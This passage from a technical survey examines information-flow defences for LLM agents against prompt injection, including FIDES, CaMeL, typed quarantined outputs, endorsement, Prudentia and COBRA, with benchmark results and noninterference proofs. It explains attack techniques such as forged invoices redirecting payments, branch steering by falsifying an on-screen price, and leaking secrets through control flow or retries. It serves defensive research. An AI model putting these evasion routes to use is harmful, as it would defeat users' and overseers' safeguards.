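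The planner can also inspect a variable's contents. This adds the text to the conversation and raises the conversation's label, which restricts later calls. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* presents this option as the main difference from CaMeL, whose planner must finish writing the program before any tool returns a result.

### Tasks that need a look at the data

Some tasks are impossible for a planner that cannot look. Costa and colleagues draw the line with a formal definition. A task consists of a request, some tools and a set D of possible states of the data, such as all the inboxes the user might have. For each state d, let S(d) be the set of action sequences that solve the task, where a sequence consists of tool calls and a final answer. The task is data-independent if some sequence works for every state:

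⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D.

A task is data-dependent if no single sequence works for every state. A sequence may refer to data by variable name, so more tasks are data-independent than the term suggests.

A user might ask an agent to forward the top three emails in the inbox to a colleague on Slack. The basic planner reads the emails and copies their text into a message, so it makes the send call with untrusted text in its context. A variable-passing planner makes one call to read the emails into a variable and another to send the variable, and these two calls are correct whatever the inbox contains.

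If the user wants a summary of the three emails instead, the planner needs a third call, in which the quarantined model writes the summary into a second variable. The sequence of calls is still the same for every inbox, and the decision to send still depends only on the user's request. An attacker can still corrupt the summary's contents. A policy that also required trusted arguments could prevent that, but then the agent could never send a summary of a stranger's email.

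Now suppose the user asks the agent to check whether any of the three emails requests a meeting and, if so, to create the calendar event. Consider two inboxes that differ in one email, where only the first inbox contains a meeting request, for Friday at 3pm. The agent should create an event only for the first inbox. But a planner that sees only the variable's name receives the same input in both cases. If it creates an event with probability p, it is right with probability p for the first inbox and 1 − p for the second. A more intelligent model cannot do better. The quarantined model could work out the answer, but that answer would go into another variable whose value the planner cannot see.

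The next step has to depend on some information about the emails. If the planner reads them in full, the trusted-context rule blocks the calendar call. FIDES can instead reveal to the planner a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model. CaMeL's planner can write both branches into the program beforehand, and the extracted value determines which one runs.

### How FIDES performed

Costa and colleagues tested their planners on AgentDojo in May 2025, using GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. They compared FIDES with the basic planner and with a variable-passing planner that had no quarantined model and could not look inside variables. The attacker knew which tools the agent had and planted instructions to call them.

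Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner with GPT-4o, by the researchers' corrected count. FIDES let through 21 and the variable-passing planner none. The 21 succeeded because FIDES allows its planner to read untrusted text, and without a policy nothing restricts what the planner does next. Tool Filter, a rival defence in which the model first discards the tools it does not expect to need, let through 20. With policy checks on, no injections succeeded against any of the three planners.

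That zero excludes two kinds of attack that might still be useful to an attacker: those that changed only the agent's words, such as one that made it praise a particular hotel, and those that caused actions the policy permits, such as adding a calendar event with no participants.

The tested policy was also weaker than the full trusted-context rule. For payments, deletions and bookings, it checked the label of the call but not the labels of its arguments. It would therefore have allowed a payment to an account number that the quarantined model had copied from a forged invoice. The same flaw let an attacker replace Bob's address. The attack in the test was designed to make the agent issue extra tool calls, so it tested this weakness poorly.

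The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed when nobody was attacking, first without policy checks and then with them.

| Model and planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | 75.0 → 37.0 | 70.0 → 73.0 | 98.8 → 37.5 | 93.3 → 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, variable-passing | 47.5 → 48.0 | 43.0 → 44.0 | 57.4 → 56.3 | 38.1 → 35.2 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 63.5 → 59.0 | 50.0 → 41.0 | 65.0 → 52.5 | 63.8 → 47.6 |
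| o1, basic | 70.0 → 48.0 | 82.0 → 75.0 | 96.2 → 37.5 | 87.6 → 17.1 |
| o1, variable-passing | 24.5 → 26.0 | 2.0 → 4.0 | 28.8 → 33.8 | 17.2 → 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES | 77.5 → 64.5 | 75.0 → 68.0 | 78.8 → 56.2 | 79.0 → 54.3 |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES with policy checks completed 50% of tasks with GPT-4o and 61% with o1, which is 8 and 16 percentage points more than the basic planner under the same policies. Without any defense, the basic planner completed about 84% with either model, still 23 points more than FIDES with o1. The basic planner kept its usefulness under the policies only in the travel setting, because many travel tasks use tools that the policy allows after the agent has read untrusted data, as long as nothing leaks.

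The stronger model, o1, helped most with handling variables. With the policies off, FIDES trailed the basic planner by 24 points with GPT-4o and by 6 with o1. GPT-4o did not always use the quarantined model correctly, and it sometimes confused variable names.

Oddly, the variable-passing planner did much worse with o1 than with GPT-4o. Some of its successes with GPT-4o had been guesses. For example, when asked for the price of a New Year's gift, it could not read the transaction descriptions, so it picked the only transaction dated 1 January. The planner was instructed to stop if it needed to see hidden data, and o1 may have followed that instruction more often than GPT-4o did.

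Costa and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's tasks by hand. They judged 5% of workspace tasks and 10% of travel tasks to be data-dependent, compared with 44% in banking and 43% in Slack. These numbers seem to justify Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' optimism about email and calendar assistants, but the same optimism is not justified for an agent that pays bills according to instructions in a file.

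The same percentages set a rough ceiling on task completion. Under the tested policies, a perfect model should be able to complete every data-independent task, or about 95% of tasks in the workspace, 90% in travel, 56% in banking and 57% in Slack. With o1, FIDES reached the ceiling in banking and came within 3 points of it in Slack. The ceiling is only rough because a few data-dependent tasks succeeded by luck. In one, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner changed the password based on the visible amounts, without reading the hidden descriptions.

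Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4o and o1, which date from 2024. Newer models should close much of the gap in the workspace and travel settings, where the failures were largely the model's own mistakes. They cannot improve results much in banking and Slack while the planner has no safe way to get information from untrusted text.

FIDES can enforce yes-or-no answers through constrained decoding, which restricts a model's output to a given form. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their test because they found it unnecessary for most of the benchmark's tasks, so their solution to the meeting request went untested. Garby and colleagues also note this omission.

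The scores are a best case for labelling, because the researchers fitted their hand-assigned labels to the known attacks and tuned the planner's instructions on the workspace tasks. FIDES also created variables only for untrusted data, never for secret data, so the test gives little evidence of how well an agent copes when it has to hide secret data from its own planner.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a later paper by largely the same Microsoft team, tested newer reasoning models. With o3-mini, FIDES completed 50.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking a person for approval, and the basic planner with labels completed 35.5%. The paper disputes the usual comparison with an undefended agent that never asks for permission, because real products ask before consequential actions. An agent without labels that had to ask before each such action completed only 24.3% of the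 tasks without asking. FIDES also sometimes inspected variables unnecessarily, because its planner did not have access to the policies. A planner with access to them scored up to 25% higher on data-independent tasks.

Outside researchers have checked the result for the basic planner, but not for FIDES itself. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied the FIDES policy to AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent, which hides nothing from its planner. The agent also used a simple defence built into the benchmark, repeating the user's request after every batch of tool results. Without attacks, it completed 33.2% of tasks, down from 83.7% without the policy and somewhat below the 42% average that Costa and colleagues measured for their basic planner with GPT-4o. Attacks had an effect in 0.3% of attacked runs, always through the agent's final reply, which the policy did not check.

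## Letting untrusted data influence a plan

To act on the meeting request, a planner has to learn something from an untrusted email. Researchers have proposed several compromises that let some untrusted information affect what the agent does next. They differ in how much information they let through, who authorizes it, and what the agent can do as a result.

### Answers too narrow to hold an instruction

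The quarantined model can read the email and reply in a fixed form. FIDES handles the meeting request like this:

1. The planner has a tool read the emails into a variable.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether any of them requests a meeting, and demands a Boolean, which is either true or false.
3. It looks at the Boolean.
4. If the Boolean is true, it has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into a second variable.
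5. It passes that variable to the calendar tool without looking inside.

Strictly speaking, the Boolean is untrusted, so looking at it makes the conversation untrusted, and the trusted-context rule would block the last call. Costa and colleagues therefore add a type to each label and order the types by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

An enum is one item from a fixed list, and a string can be any text. When the program combines two pieces of data, it joins their types along with the rest of their labels. A policy can then allow a calendar call after the planner has read an untrusted Boolean but block it after the planner has read an untrusted string.

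In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) build whole agents around this idea. Their quarantined model may pass the planner only integers, floats, Booleans and items from a list that the developer has vetted. Free text can still be passed in variables that the planner cannot read.

In the shopping agent, the quarantined model scores each product review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is. The planner works from the median scores and the number of reviews. In the calendar agent, the quarantined model turns an email thread into a list of one-hour slots. In the more elaborate bug-fixing agent, the quarantined model reads a public bug report and returns a category of bug, an estimate of how large the fix will be, and a list of suspicious places in the code, each given as a file number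 and two line numbers. A second model, which never sees the report, writes three repair plans from this list. A quarantined judge that has seen the report picks one by number.

The attack success rate fell to zero in all three cases, although each test used a single prepared injection. However, the developer must foresee what information the planner will need. For example, a bug report explains in words what goes wrong and when, but the repairing model gets only a category and some line numbers.

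### Counting bits

An answer picked from n options carries at most log₂(n) bits, so a Boolean carries at most 1 bit and an eight-way choice at most 3. An answer carries less if the attacker only partly controls it.

These amounts add up over a task. Forty answers, each chosen from eight options, carry up to 40 × 3 = 120 bits, enough for 15 characters of text at 8 bits each. Answers can also leak secrets. If the planner asks about a confidential document and an outsider can see which action follows each answer, five such answers are enough to reveal a four-digit PIN, because 8⁵ = 32,768 is more than the 10,000 possible PINs.

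The types in FIDES do not record this total. The join of two Booleans is again Boolean, so a conversation containing forty yes-or-no answers has the same type as one containing a single answer. A developer who wants a limit has to count the answers separately.

Numbers need a limit too, because they can encode text. A 64-bit integer has room for eight characters, and an integer of unlimited size has room for any text. Jacob and colleagues argue that an integer cannot contain a command because a command needs free text, but this depends on the planner not decoding numbers into words. They cap the length of lists to prevent this kind of attack, and a range such as 0 to 10 does the same for a single number.

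### Why bits do not measure harm

Suppose a user tells an agent to pay an invoice if it matches an order. The planner asks the quarantined model whether they match and gets a one-bit answer. If an attacker wrote the invoice and can sway the answer, that one bit determines whether the agent pays. But a long summary that the user only reads can carry thousands of bits of attacker influence and do much less damage.

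The same is true of secrets. A medical test result, positive or negative, is one bit, and it may be the only thing in the letter that the patient wants to hide.

A narrow answer can still be false. Jacob and colleagues exclude false inputs from their threat model, arguing that such inputs don't change the agent's task. Their claim that the bug-fixing agent's patches are guaranteed safe therefore covers only injected commands. A false bug report could still direct the agent to security code that works correctly and give it a category of bug that could prompt a harmful change. The shopping agent is better protected against lies because it uses the median review score, which barely changes when one review in twenty is fake. That protection comes from how the agent uses the scores and has little to do with their size in bits.

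A developer therefore has to consider what the worst available answer would cause. Costa and colleagues suggest letting the quarantined model choose among tasks such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email. This choice carries about 1.6 bits. It is harmless if the agent can forward mail only to the user's assistant, but dangerous if the attacker can also influence the address.

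### Endorsement and declassification

A policy that accepts an untrusted Boolean in effect trusts it. Deliberately relabelling untrusted data as trusted is called endorsement, and deliberately relabelling secret data as less secret is called declassification. Garby and colleagues object that endorsement is hard to audit in FIDES, because a reviewer who sees that a policy let a value through can't tell whether it was an intended exception or a leak. Their LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents, makes endorsement an explicit step called `endorse`, so a reviewer can search a program for every use of it.

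In their example, an agent sorts an incoming email into a category and uses the category as the subject of its reply. The mail tool insists on a trusted subject. The category came from a stranger's email, so the tool would refuse it unless the program endorsed it first. After endorsement, the value has this label:

context ⊔ (requested integrity, the value's own confidentiality)

Because of the second part of the pair, a secret password stays secret when it is endorsed. A theorem in the next section makes this separation precise. Because of the join with the context, `endorse` has no effect where untrusted data has already influenced the program. If a model reads an attacker's page and then writes code full of endorsements, that code runs in an untrusted context and its results stay untrusted.

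This protection fails if the program has already mistakenly endorsed the attacker's text. The model's code would then run as trusted, and its own endorsements would succeed. Garby and colleagues address this with a wrapper, `robust_endorse`, which marks every value it endorses and halts the program if anything tries to endorse a marked value again. They also bar generated code from using the plain `endorse`. They have not yet found a formal definition of what the wrapper guarantees.

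A second wrapper endorses only values from a short fixed list. In ordinary notation, it works roughly like this:

```
candidate = endorse(category)
if candidate in ["billing", "general", "complaint"]:
    use candidate      # trusted
else:
    use category       # still untrusted
```

The program must endorse the untrusted category before testing it. If it tested the category first, the test would make the context untrusted, and the endorsement inside the branch would have no effect. The list must also be fixed in advance, since an attacker who could extend it would remove the log₂(n) limit. Garby and colleagues leave a formal proof of that limit to future work.

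No such list exists for account numbers or amounts. When a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the agent has to trust an account number it has never seen. The justification is that the user told the agent to rely on the file, and the planner wrote the endorsement into the program before anything untrusted could influence it. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that neither wrapper justifies this trust. If someone has tampered with the bill, the money goes to the wrong account. A later section reports how their agent performs without endorsement.

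A system can also endorse data automatically. Costa and colleagues mention upgrading a document to "trusted" after a prompt-injection detector has passed it, but they warn that this can weaken the guarantee. A malicious document that got past the detector would be labeled trusted.

Declassification also carries the risk that an attacker chooses when it happens. Robust declassification, the principle behind the trusted-context rule, prevents this. For example, if Marco is not on the list of readers for the sales figures, the agent is still allowed to send them to him when Alex asks it to, but not when the idea came from Marco's email.

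### Asking the user

The remaining authority is the user. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* gives the example of GitHub Copilot Chat, which reads files on its own but needs approval for its other tool calls. Frequent prompts lead to confirmation fatigue, the careless clicking that Willison expected. Labels can reduce prompts because only calls that fail the policy check need approval.

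The same Microsoft paper presents Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES that plans its actions to keep such calls rare. Before it looks inside a variable, it must state why it needs to and which calls it intends to make next. It can then ask the user to endorse the contents, or read them without asking, which makes the conversation untrusted. Suppose an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential call. The agent has to ask only once if the user endorses the email, but ten times if it reads the email without endorsement. If it doesn't need to make any consequential calls afterwards, it can read the email without asking at all.

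Asking the user to endorse an email can replace ten approval prompts with one, but it changes what the user is judging. Each of the ten prompts would show a specific action. The endorsement request shows the email's text before anyone knows exactly what the agent will do with it, so a user who misses one hostile line approves everything that follows from that line. The Microsoft team left declassification out of Prudentia because of a similar problem with secrets. Whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation, so the user approves each one separately.

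On AgentDojo, the team measured the total number of approvals an agent needed across all the tasks it completed, and the share of tasks it completed with at most k approvals each (TCR@k). With the reasoning model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average over the whole benchmark. Adding labels reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8. Prudentia's clearest gain over FIDES came with o4-mini, where it needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, although Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). With o3-mini and no approvals allowed, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks, 9 percentage points more than FIDES.

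The total counts only completed tasks, so an agent can lower it by failing more often. That explains little of the o4-mini result, where the completion rates are close. A larger gap in the evidence is that the study had no human participants. The team assumed that users approve every legitimate call and stop every malicious one, which confirmation fatigue puts in doubt. Ordinary code triggers each prompt, so an attacker cannot prevent it from appearing but may be able to influence its text. The team suggests showing the labels and the origin of the data in each prompt, and leaves the design to future work.

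### Plans for an agent that uses a screen

Computer-use agents operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, so almost every step depends on untrusted data. The planner cannot predict where a button will be, whether the browser is already open or whether a cookie notice will cover the page. Policies are also harder to write, because a click at some position on the screen might open a tab or confirm a bank transfer, whereas a call to an email tool has a clear meaning.

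Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting. Before any model processes the screen, their planner writes one program with a branch for each situation it anticipates. At each step, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. Another quarantined query checks the description against a condition in the plan, such as whether a login page is showing, and returns a Boolean. The interpreter uses the Boolean to pick a branch before the agent clicks or types.

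Plans for computer use are much larger than those for ordinary tools. CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo averaged 3.7 branches and 4.9 tool calls, while the programs for computer use averaged 39.7 and 41.1. Roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop applications, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. It improved the results of small open models by up to 19%, because a stronger model did their planning.

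An attacker cannot add an action to such a program, but can still influence which of the approved branches the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, a plan might tell the agent to buy an item if the displayed price is at most $50. Anyone who can change the price the vision model reads can then decide whether the agent buys the item. The attacker can do this without putting instructions on the page, because making a single Boolean condition look true is enough.

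Foerster and colleagues tried two checks. One compares the screenshot with the page's code, and the other uses a second vision model to confirm the first model's reading of the screenshot. They also built attacks that exploit weaknesses in each check. An attacker who can write part of a page can influence its code as well as its appearance, so these checks offer no guarantee.

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, tested agents on STEER-Bench, a set of 101 tasks in nine domains, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and clinical doses. Branch steering attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% against a dual-model agent of the kind Foerster and colleagues built. Keeping the planner from seeing the screen therefore lowered the success rate only slightly.

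The two percentages are less exact than they look. Only 74 of STEER-Bench's 199 attack cases can run on these two agents, and no whole number of successes out of 74 gives either figure. Both figures can be reproduced by averaging the rates for each group of tasks, weighted by the group's full number of attack cases, including those the agents could not run. The agents also used different models. The standard agent used only the small vision model UI-TARS-1.5-7B, while the dual-model agent had GPT-5 as its planner. Neither point changes the finding that most attacks succeeded against both agents.

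### Limiting what each branch may do

Zingrillo and colleagues propose COBRA, a defence that limits what the agent can do after it takes a branch. The planner first writes a branching program from the user's request. Ordinary code then lists the branches, and the planner annotates each one with the sites it may contact, the tools it may use and the values it may send. If the task needs a critical value that neither the request nor an authorised source can supply, COBRA asks the user for it. This all happens before any model sees the screen, so nothing on a web page can add a permission or trigger a question.

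When the program runs, the vision model must return each observation in a declared form, such as a number for a price, or indicate that the information is not visible. Ordinary code evaluates the condition and activates the limits for the chosen branch and any branches enclosing it. When the agent leaves the branch, that branch's permissions lapse.

COBRA enforces the limits by checking network traffic, because a click alone does not show what it will cause. One checkpoint inspects web requests, and another inspects calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. If a branch allows a payment of $40, COBRA rejects a request with $80 in the payment field, whatever the screen displayed.

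None of the 199 STEER-Bench attacks succeeded against COBRA. When Zingrillo and colleagues switched off the component that each group of attacks was meant to test, 55% to 100% of that group's attacks succeeded. COBRA kept 97% of the dual-model agent's performance on legitimate tasks and wrongly blocked 4 of 138 legitimate runs.

The benchmark counts an attack as successful when the harmful action breaks the limits in force at that moment. Zero successful attacks is therefore good evidence that the checkpoints work, but weaker evidence that the language-model planner sets the right limits. An attacker can still steer the agent between branches as long as every request stays within the limits. For example, a false price could make the agent buy an item that the user would have declined, if the purchase satisfies the limits. COBRA still caps the damage that a wrong answer can do, which is more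 useful than a cap on bits.

With an approved sitemap, a machine-readable list of a site's operations, COBRA can allow one operation and refuse another. Without one, it can only allow or refuse the whole site. On the WASP benchmark, which plants injections on copies of GitLab and Reddit, COBRA without sitemaps blocked 5 attacks that contacted other sites but missed all 14 that misused an operation on the permitted site. With sitemaps, it blocked all 19. Two further attacks differed from legitimate behaviour only in the wording of a comment, which COBRA's rules cannot judge. Few websites publish such sitemaps. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a crawler that drafts them, and its drafts contained every necessary operation for 18 of 25 website tasks.

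Planning without seeing the screen remains costly. The table shows the share of 361 desktop tasks that each agent completed within five attempts.

| Models | Standard agent | COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, with GPT-5 as COBRA's planner | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 in both roles | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles | 51.0% | 38.8% |

The small model gained because GPT-5 planned for it. The two stronger models lost 12 to 17 percentage points because they could no longer adjust their plans to what they saw. These losses occurred under only the looser, site-level limits, since none of the websites in this test had an approved sitemap. On a version of the test that allowed a single attempt, merging five candidate plans into one larger program raised the number of completed tasks from 78 to 105.

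The checkpoints cannot inspect some harmful actions. An email program may send mail through a protocol that COBRA does not cover, and a desktop application may write directly to disk. Even an ordinary purchase can get past the price limit if the checkout request contains only item numbers, because COBRA then has to read the total from the screen, where an advertisement or a customer review can imitate it.

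## What can be proved about a random planner

COBRA's checkpoints reject an $80 payment in a branch that allows $40, whatever led the agent to attempt it. A planner that samples its output may attempt such a payment in one run and not in the next, but a rule about individual tool calls holds for every output the planner could produce. Noninterference compares runs with each other, so for a random planner it has to be stated in terms of probabilities. In either case, whether the agent completes its task still depends on chance.

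### Rules about individual calls

Suppose a monitor refuses every payment above $40. A well-behaved planner might request a larger payment once in a thousand runs and a hijacked one every time, but the probability that the payment goes through is zero in both cases. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves a general version of this result. The proof covers every sequence of actions an agent might propose, however the language model behaves. It assumes that every effect passes through the monitor and that the surrounding code correctly translates each action into the events the rules describe.

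Randomness does matter when the check itself can be wrong, for example when a policy relies on a classifier to detect confidential text. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate upper bounds on the probability of a violation in such cases. In their example, a classifier gives one message a 0.45 probability of referring to a protected company and another message 0.25. A monitor that checks each message separately against a threshold of 0.5 would let the agent send both to an outside service. The probability that at least one refers to the company is 0.59 if the two events are independent, and could be as high as 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 if they are not. The bound has to cover the higher value because classifier errors within one run are often related.

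The classifier's failure rate is estimated from trials, with a margin for sampling error. At 95% confidence, a detector that made no mistakes in 300 trials could still fail up to about 1% of the time. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers cannot change these rates. That is reasonable if the classifier reads only trusted text, but doubtful for a detector that reads the attacker's text, given that Nasr and colleagues got past 12 published defences with tailored attacks.

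Rules about tool calls do not make the planner competent. If a task takes ten steps and the planner gets each one right independently with probability 0.9, it completes the task about 35% of the time. Allowing three independent attempts at the whole task raises that to about 72%, but retries can also leak secrets, as we will see with CaMeL's retry loop.

### Rules that compare runs

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that proposes times for a team meeting. The user lets it reveal which slots are free, but not why the others are busy. Suppose it offers Tuesday when the busy block on Monday is an ordinary meeting, and Wednesday when the block is a confidential interview. Both slots are free, so neither proposal is wrong on its own, but comparing the two runs shows that the choice of day leaks why Monday is busy.

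Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot detect any leak of this kind if it observes one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. Any proposal the assistant makes could also have come from an assistant that ignored the reason. For a random agent, the property to check is that the probability of each proposal does not depend on the reason, and even a monitor that compares many runs can gather only statistical evidence about that. The researchers also asked nine language models to judge the actions in a test case one at a time. The models approved nearly all of them, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together.

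Label tracking gets around the impossibility result by accepting false alarms, which is why label creep is so hard to avoid.

A toy case shows how much a random planner can reveal without ever quoting a secret. The planner reads one secret bit. If the bit is 1, it sends the word "hello" to an outsider with probability 0.9, and if the bit is 0, with probability 0.1. The statistical distance between the two cases is half the sum of the differences in probability:

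½ (|0.9 − 0.1| + |0.1 − 0.9|) = 0.8

A distance of 0 means that the outsider learns nothing, and a distance of 1 means that the outsider can always tell the cases apart. If both values of the bit are equally likely, an outsider who guesses 1 after receiving a message and 0 otherwise is right 90% of the time. The outsider learns 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits from one run, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about a coin flip that lands heads with probability p. After three independent runs with the same secret, the majority of the three guesses is right 97% of the time.

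Probabilistic noninterference requires every visible outcome to have the same probability for both values of the secret. The classical definition, which requires identical outputs in any two runs with the same public inputs, is too strict for this planner. It would forbid choosing at random between "hi" and "hello", even though that choice reveals nothing. Requiring only that the same outputs be possible would be too weak, because the toy planner can send or stay silent whatever the bit is and would pass even if the bit changed how likely it was to send.

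### Explicit secrecy

FIDES has a weaker guarantee. Costa and colleagues show that its planning loop with taint tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which covers what the agent's actions do to data but not how the agent chose them.

Take any stretch of a run and hold its sequence of actions fixed. Together these actions amount to a function g, which turns the stored data at the start into the stored data at the end. Queries to the model leave the stored data alone, so only tool calls contribute to g. Write d₁ =L d₂ if two states of the data agree on everything public. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if, for its starting state d₁,

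g(d₁) =L g(d₂) for every d₂ such that d₁ =L d₂.

Explicit secrecy requires that the same actions, run on different secrets, produce the same public data. A call that copies a salary into a public message violates this, because a different salary would produce a different message. The toy planner satisfies it because neither of its possible actions, sending "hello" or doing nothing, uses the secret bit. Only the choice between them depends on the bit, and explicit secrecy doesn't cover that choice.

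Costa and colleagues also assume that the model is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same conversation. A sampled model can give different answers. This probably matters little here, because randomness affects which actions the planner picks, and explicit secrecy takes those actions as given. It would matter a great deal for a proof of noninterference.

An observer who can see the sequence of tool calls may therefore still learn something from the agent's decisions. The permitted-readers rule has a similar gap, since it checks the labels on the data a call sends but not the label on the decision to make the call. Costa and colleagues defend explicit secrecy by pointing out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a tracker for Android phones, settled for the same property. Garby and colleagues reply that explicit secrecy is weakest where programs can turn data into control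 and back again, because a program can then copy a secret efficiently through its choices alone. Agents that write and run code are programs of this kind.

### The branch not taken

Stopping leaks through a program's choices requires tracking those choices. The usual method gives the program its own label, called the program-counter label, which joins the labels of all the conditions that led to the current step. Anything the program assigns inside a branch that depends on a secret then becomes secret.

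In 1974 Fenton described a program that defeats this method. Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues (2015), in *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, give a modern version, in which z is secret and x and y start out public:

```
x = false
y = false
if not z: x = true
if not x: y = true
```

| Step | When z is true | When z is false |
|---|---|---|
| `if not z: x = true` | Skipped, so x stays false and public | Runs, so x becomes true and secret |
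| `if not x: y = true` | Runs, so y becomes true and public | Skipped, so y stays false and public |

In both runs y ends up public and equal to z, although the tracker followed its rules at every step. When z is true, the leak comes from the skipped assignment to x, which the tracker never labels.

The standard fix is the "no high upgrade" rule, which forbids a program from changing a public variable while its program-counter label is secret. Under this rule, the program stops at the third line when z is false and finishes as before when z is true. Someone who can see whether it finished still learns z, but the program can no longer put secrets into public variables and continue running.

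The rule also stops harmless programs, such as one that changes x inside a secret branch and never uses x again. A more lenient rule by Austin and Flanagan allows the assignment, marks the variable as partially leaked, and stops the program only if it later branches on that variable. Bichhawat and colleagues extend this rule from two labels to any lattice, which would include lists of readers.

In an agent, the conversation with the model is a variable of this kind. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a program tells the model to remember that x is false and then, only if a secret is true, tells it to set x to true. Their LLMbda interpreter halts the program at the second message because the conversation is still public but the decision to add to it depends on the secret.

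CaMeL lacks this rule. Its interpreter raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs, so a program like Fenton's can copy a fact about a secret bank balance into a public variable and then email it. CaMeL does block the more obvious version, in which the program sends the email from inside the branch that depends on the balance.

Garby and colleagues found another gap outside CaMeL's interpreter. When a program fails, an ordinary Python loop asks the planner for a new one and starts again with clean labels. Whether a policy blocked the failed program can depend on a secret, and that information carries over into the next attempt despite the clean labels. Repeated retries can therefore recover a whole secret one bit at a time. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes back, which may reduce the leak, but there is no proof that it does. The researchers also found that inserting an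 untrusted value into a string makes it trusted. They explain that information-flow control is easy to get wrong, particularly where the tracked part of a system meets the rest.

### Noninterference for probability distributions

LLMbda tracks information flow through the whole agent. Programs in this language can send the model a message, receive an answer, clear the conversation, or branch off a temporary copy of it. An answer may be code, which the program then runs. That code starts with the conversation's label as its program-counter label, so nothing it computes can have a less restrictive label than the text the model had read.

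A guarantee for such programs must cover runs that never finish as well as randomness. Security researchers usually settle for termination-insensitive noninterference, which allows a secret to affect only whether a program finishes. *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (2022), by Hunt, Sands and Stucki, gives the example of a program that finishes only when a secret number is zero or less. The program meets this standard, though anyone who sees it finish learns that the number is not positive.

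For a random program, let μ(q) be the probability that a run finishes with a result that looks like q to a given observer. These probabilities may add up to less than 1. The remainder, h(μ), is the probability that the run does not finish, either because it goes on forever or because a failed label check halts it.

Garby and colleagues tried a definition that compares only the runs that finish, and found it to be wrong. Suppose a program picks 0 or 1 at random, and gets stuck if both its pick and the secret are 1. Otherwise it outputs its pick. The secret affects only whether the program finishes, so the definition should accept it. But the definition rejects it, because among the runs that finish, the output is 0 half the time when the secret is 0 and every time when the secret is 1.

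Their definition instead uses a general recipe from *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information*. Two distributions μ and ν are compatible if there is a third, ω, such that

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1.

Two distributions are compatible if both could have come from the same distribution, with different runs cut short. Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference requires that whenever two starting points look the same to an observer, the resulting distributions are compatible. Garby and colleagues prove that every LLMbda program without endorsement, even one that runs code written by the model, has this property for every observer. The proof assumes nothing about what the model outputs. Smith and Alpízar had already reached essentially the same condition in 2011 for programs that flip coins, and so had Unruh in cryptography.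 This is some evidence that the condition is the right one.

The smallest possible ω assigns each result q the larger of μ(q) and ν(q), so compatibility holds exactly when these larger values add up to at most 1. In the toy case they add up to 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so the planner fails the test.

Compatibility also limits the leak:

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ ½ (h(μ) + h(ν))

The left side is the statistical distance between the results of finished runs, and the right side is the average probability of not finishing. Compatibility implies this bound because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference. The same algebra works in reverse, so the bound and compatibility are equivalent. If both programs always finish, the distance is zero and the guarantee is full probabilistic noninterference. If the model is deterministic, the definition becomes ordinary termination-insensitive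 noninterference.

If a monitor halts the agent exactly when the secret bit is 1, the agent finishes with probability 1 when the bit is 0 and never finishes when it is 1. The distance is ½ |1 − 0| = 0.5, and the average probability of halting is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, so the bound holds with equality. But anyone who can see whether the agent stopped learns the bit with certainty. Counting "halted" as an outcome raises the distance to 1. In general, the distance with halting included can be as large as the greater of the two halting probabilities.

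This also matters for the toy planner. In LLMbda, even the constant "hello" becomes secret if the program produces it because of a secret, so passing it to a mail tool that accepts only public text would halt the run. Suppose the program would otherwise send the outsider a routine receipt afterwards. The receipt now arrives with probability 0.1 if the bit is 1 and 0.9 if it is 0. The label check blocks the message, but an outsider who expects a receipt can tell the two cases apart as well as before, because a missing receipt reveals that the run halted.

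A leak of one bit per run may be tolerable if nobody can run the agent repeatedly. Garby and colleagues therefore keep their agent's retry loop inside the tracked language. The planner first tests programs on mock data, where it can fail and retry without affecting anything real, and then writes a final program for the live run. A failed label check in the live run ends the task. However, the theorem covers only a single run, so an ordinary scheduler that restarted failed runs would reintroduce the gap found in CaMeL.

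### How the proof works

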